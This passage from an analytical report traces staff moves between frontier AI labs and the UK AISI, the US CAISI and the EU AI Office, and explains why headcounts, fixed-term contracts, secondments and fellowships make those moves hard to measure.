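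In *Reflections on AISI*, he says he left DeepMind believing that most of the safety research he wanted to do was better suited to an AI company. He now calls this "a bad take". He thinks some research, such as work that needs full access to the most capable models, is easiest to do inside a lab, but that company safety teams pursue a fairly narrow range of strategies. When he left AISI to start his nonprofit, he planned to keep advising the institute, so a dataset that lists one employer per person would miss part of his work.

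Jade Leung went from leading OpenAI's governance team to being AISI's chief technology officer. In August 2025 she also became the prime minister's AI adviser and began splitting her time between the two jobs (Markson, 2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*). This left AISI with less of her time but the same headcount.

Several other senior moves were within government. AISI's founding director, Oliver Ilott, stayed in government when he was promoted to a post in AISI's parent department. His replacement, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ and had worked in government since 2007 (Transformer, *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*). Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, saw the appointment as a step away from safety and towards security and defence. Henry de Zoete was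 director by September 2026, when the Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to him, so AISI had three directors in about a year.

AISI used to be part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but its GOV.UK page, *AI Security Institute*, now places it in the Cabinet Office. Staffing data sorted by department would show all its staff changing employer.

Peter Wallich left AISI for the Constellation Institute, an independent organisation where he now manages the relaunch of the Astra Fellowship, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. At AISI he helped develop training on frontier AI that has reached over 400 civil servants.

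There is good evidence that people move from labs to AISI. Irving and Wallich both left AISI for nonprofits, but they are only two people from an organisation with more than 100 technical staff. The net flow between AISI and the labs is unknown without a count of people who went back to labs.

### The US center

The American body has had less money and much less stable leadership than its British counterpart. It received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That is about an eighth of the British body's budget, according to ABC News.

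If each employee cost $250,000 a year, including benefits and overheads, the $10 million budget would pay for at most about 40 staff, with nothing left for computing. The real number could be higher if other agencies lent staff or paid for some of them. McAleese guessed about 10 full-time equivalents.

The best-known early recruit to the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was Paul Christiano. He came from ARC, an independent organisation he founded after running OpenAI's language model alignment team. NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024) lists him as the institute's head of AI safety, where his job was to design and run tests of frontier models.

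The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in early February 2025, two weeks after Donald Trump returned to office (Insurance Journal, *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role*, 2025). She later joined Anthropic.

Later that month, news broke that NIST was about to dismiss its probationary staff. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* explained that such staff are typically in their first year or two in a job, and include some recently promoted employees. The institute had existed only since 2023, so most of its staff were probably on probation. Axios reported on 19 February that the cuts meant the institute was "gutted", and Fortune (2025) called it "effectively done for".

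NIST then dismissed far fewer people than the reports had led readers to expect:

| | Reported plan, February 2025 | Dismissals on 3 March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 497 | 73 |
| Share of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees | 15% | 2% |
| Semiconductor programme (CHIPS) | 57% of incentives staff, 67% of research staff | 42 people |
| AI Safety Institute | "Gutted" | No separate count |

Axios (2025) reported that the 73 dismissed employees included no technical staff and that 42 worked in the CHIPS offices. If so, the AI institute lost at most 31 people that day, none of them technical researchers. Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) instead describes the 42 as hired under provisions of the CHIPS and Science Act. That law let NIST recruit specialists in several critical technologies, so some of the 42 may have worked outside the semiconductor programme. Either way,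 using the February plan as a record of exits would greatly overstate the dismissals.

The March figure may also understate the institute's losses, because people who expected to be fired could have resigned first. ABC News reports that people have left the center, but not how many or where they went.

Smith (2026) reports in *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* that by March 2026 CAISI was expanding and inviting AI experts to express interest in working there. In April, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, as director.

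Burns started on a Monday, and the White House pushed him out that Thursday because of his links to Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, said that Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country for the job. His removal may well discourage other lab researchers from taking government posts, especially those who would have to give up stock.

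Even this widely reported case is hard to classify. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department changed its plan while Burns was still in the onboarding process. ABC News says he was hired and then fired, while MeriTalk counts him as a director who resigned. A dataset could record a dismissal, a resignation or a cancelled appointment, and a cancelled appointment would mean that Burns never moved from a lab to government.

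His replacement, Chris Fall, had worked in federal government and academia and resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. If so, his exit is weak evidence about the center's ability to keep its staff. NIST's director took over on an acting basis.

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials out of the center. In November, ABC News described a more limited change, in which the White House had asked officials at the center to report informally to one of its offices, so it is unclear whether anyone has changed employer. If all three did move, the center would lose a noticeable share of its very small staff, though the officials would still work for the government.

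Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) says he "served" as a senior adviser at the center, which suggests he had left. The OpenAI Foundation says he still holds that post but will recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. NIST had hired him to run model evaluations, so the center has lost him for that work. His board seat is not a research job, so he has not rejoined OpenAI as a safety researcher.

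In the named cases, people joined the center from ARC and Anthropic, and its first director left for Anthropic. These cases are too few to show which direction is more common. No comparable information is available on the engineers and scientists who do most of the testing.

### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office is much larger than the US center, but most of its staff do not work on AI safety. The European Commission planned for it to have more than 140 employees when it began work in June 2024, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). The office took some time to reach that number, and a later Commission web page gives the total as more than 125, including lawyers, economists and administrative assistants.

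In 2026 a Commission vice-president told a member of the European Parliament that the European Commission's AI Office had more than 140 staff. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that over 40 of them were in the AI safety unit, and that most of those had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The unit's headcount is a better measure of the office's safety staff than the total, although some of the unit's staff may be lawyers or policy officers.

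Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the safety and compliance units together have 71 people, and that the Commission expects to add about 40 posts to them during 2027. If it fills all the posts and nobody leaves, the units will grow by about 56 per cent. But the Commission has missed staffing targets before, and it has to compete with employers that pay much more.

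Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the office recruited 27 technology specialists in two hiring rounds. It names Jan Brauner as the safety unit's first staff member. Brauner, a researcher, moved into government from the University of Oxford and the nonprofit research organisation RAND. The other specialists' previous employers would show whether the office recruits from AI safety organisations or mainly brings in newcomers. The emphasis on cybersecurity suggests that many of them are new to AI safety.

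The staff totals are evidence that the office grew, but headcounts don't show how many people left or how many moved between the office and the labs.

### Jobs designed to end

Many government posts have an end date, so ordinary retention rates can be misleading. The European Commission (2026) advertised contract posts in the AI Office's safety and compliance units that start at one year and can be extended to a total of six. Even if everyone on such contracts stayed the full six years, about 17 per cent would leave each year with steady hiring. That is more than the 12 per cent annual turnover that SignalFire's figures imply for Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

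The limit has probably not forced many people out yet. The office opened in 2024, so someone who joined that year on a six-year contract would reach the limit in 2030. People who left before then resigned, moved to another post or did not have their contracts extended. An analyst should separate these reasons and report what share of people completed their term and where people went next.

The US center may rely more on temporary staff in future. FedScoop reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that the center needed to recruit talented people for "tours of duty". He said that experts in testing AI could easily earn more in the private sector. If many of them came from labs for two years and then went back, the center would have a constant flow of staff from and to labs, even if it was working as its managers intended.

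Secondments, in which an employer lends someone to another organisation, can be mistaken for career moves. In September 2025, the British and American governments committed to exchanging staff between their institutes, according to Transformer. A British researcher who spent six months in Washington might appear on the American staff list and then disappear from it while remaining on the British payroll. Counting these changes as career moves would wrongly add one arrival and one departure to the American record.

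Horizon and TechCongress place people with technical expertise in US government offices for a limited period, and Talos prepares people for careers in European AI policy. The share of fellows who work in government during a placement mostly reflects how the programme works. Measuring retention would require data on how many fellows were still in public service a year or two after their placements ended.

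Retention rates can vary widely depending on which jobs are counted. Suppose a programme places 20 people in congressional offices for a year. A year after the placements end, 5 work in Congress, 3 at federal agencies, 7 at think tanks and 5 at AI companies. All 20 served in government, but retention is 40 per cent in public service and 25 per cent in Congress. The programme could also report that 75 per cent stayed in "policy" by including the think tanks.

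Clay's LinkedIn data include Talos alumni, but his published totals don't separate those in government from those at think tanks and other nonprofits. Many fellows placed in Congress do policy work rather than safety research. Their careers are useful evidence about the supply of expertise to government, but they should not count as moves by safety researchers.

### Records of jobs taken after leaving office

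Governments sometimes keep better records of departures than private employers do, because a former official may take confidential information or useful contacts to a company. Under the UK's business appointment rules, officials may need approval for outside jobs they take within two years of leaving. The published decisions mostly concern senior officials, so a junior AISI engineer who joined Anthropic would be unlikely to appear in them.

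Parliament can also scrutinise senior moves. In September 2026, the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to the AI minister about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. Clifford had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what assessment the government had made before agreeing to it.

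Clifford's appointment is a documented case of someone with a senior government role joining a frontier lab. However, he was not a safety researcher, his new job is not in research, and he kept a public post. Records like these mostly cover advisers and executives, whose reasons for joining a company may have little in common with those of the people who test its models.
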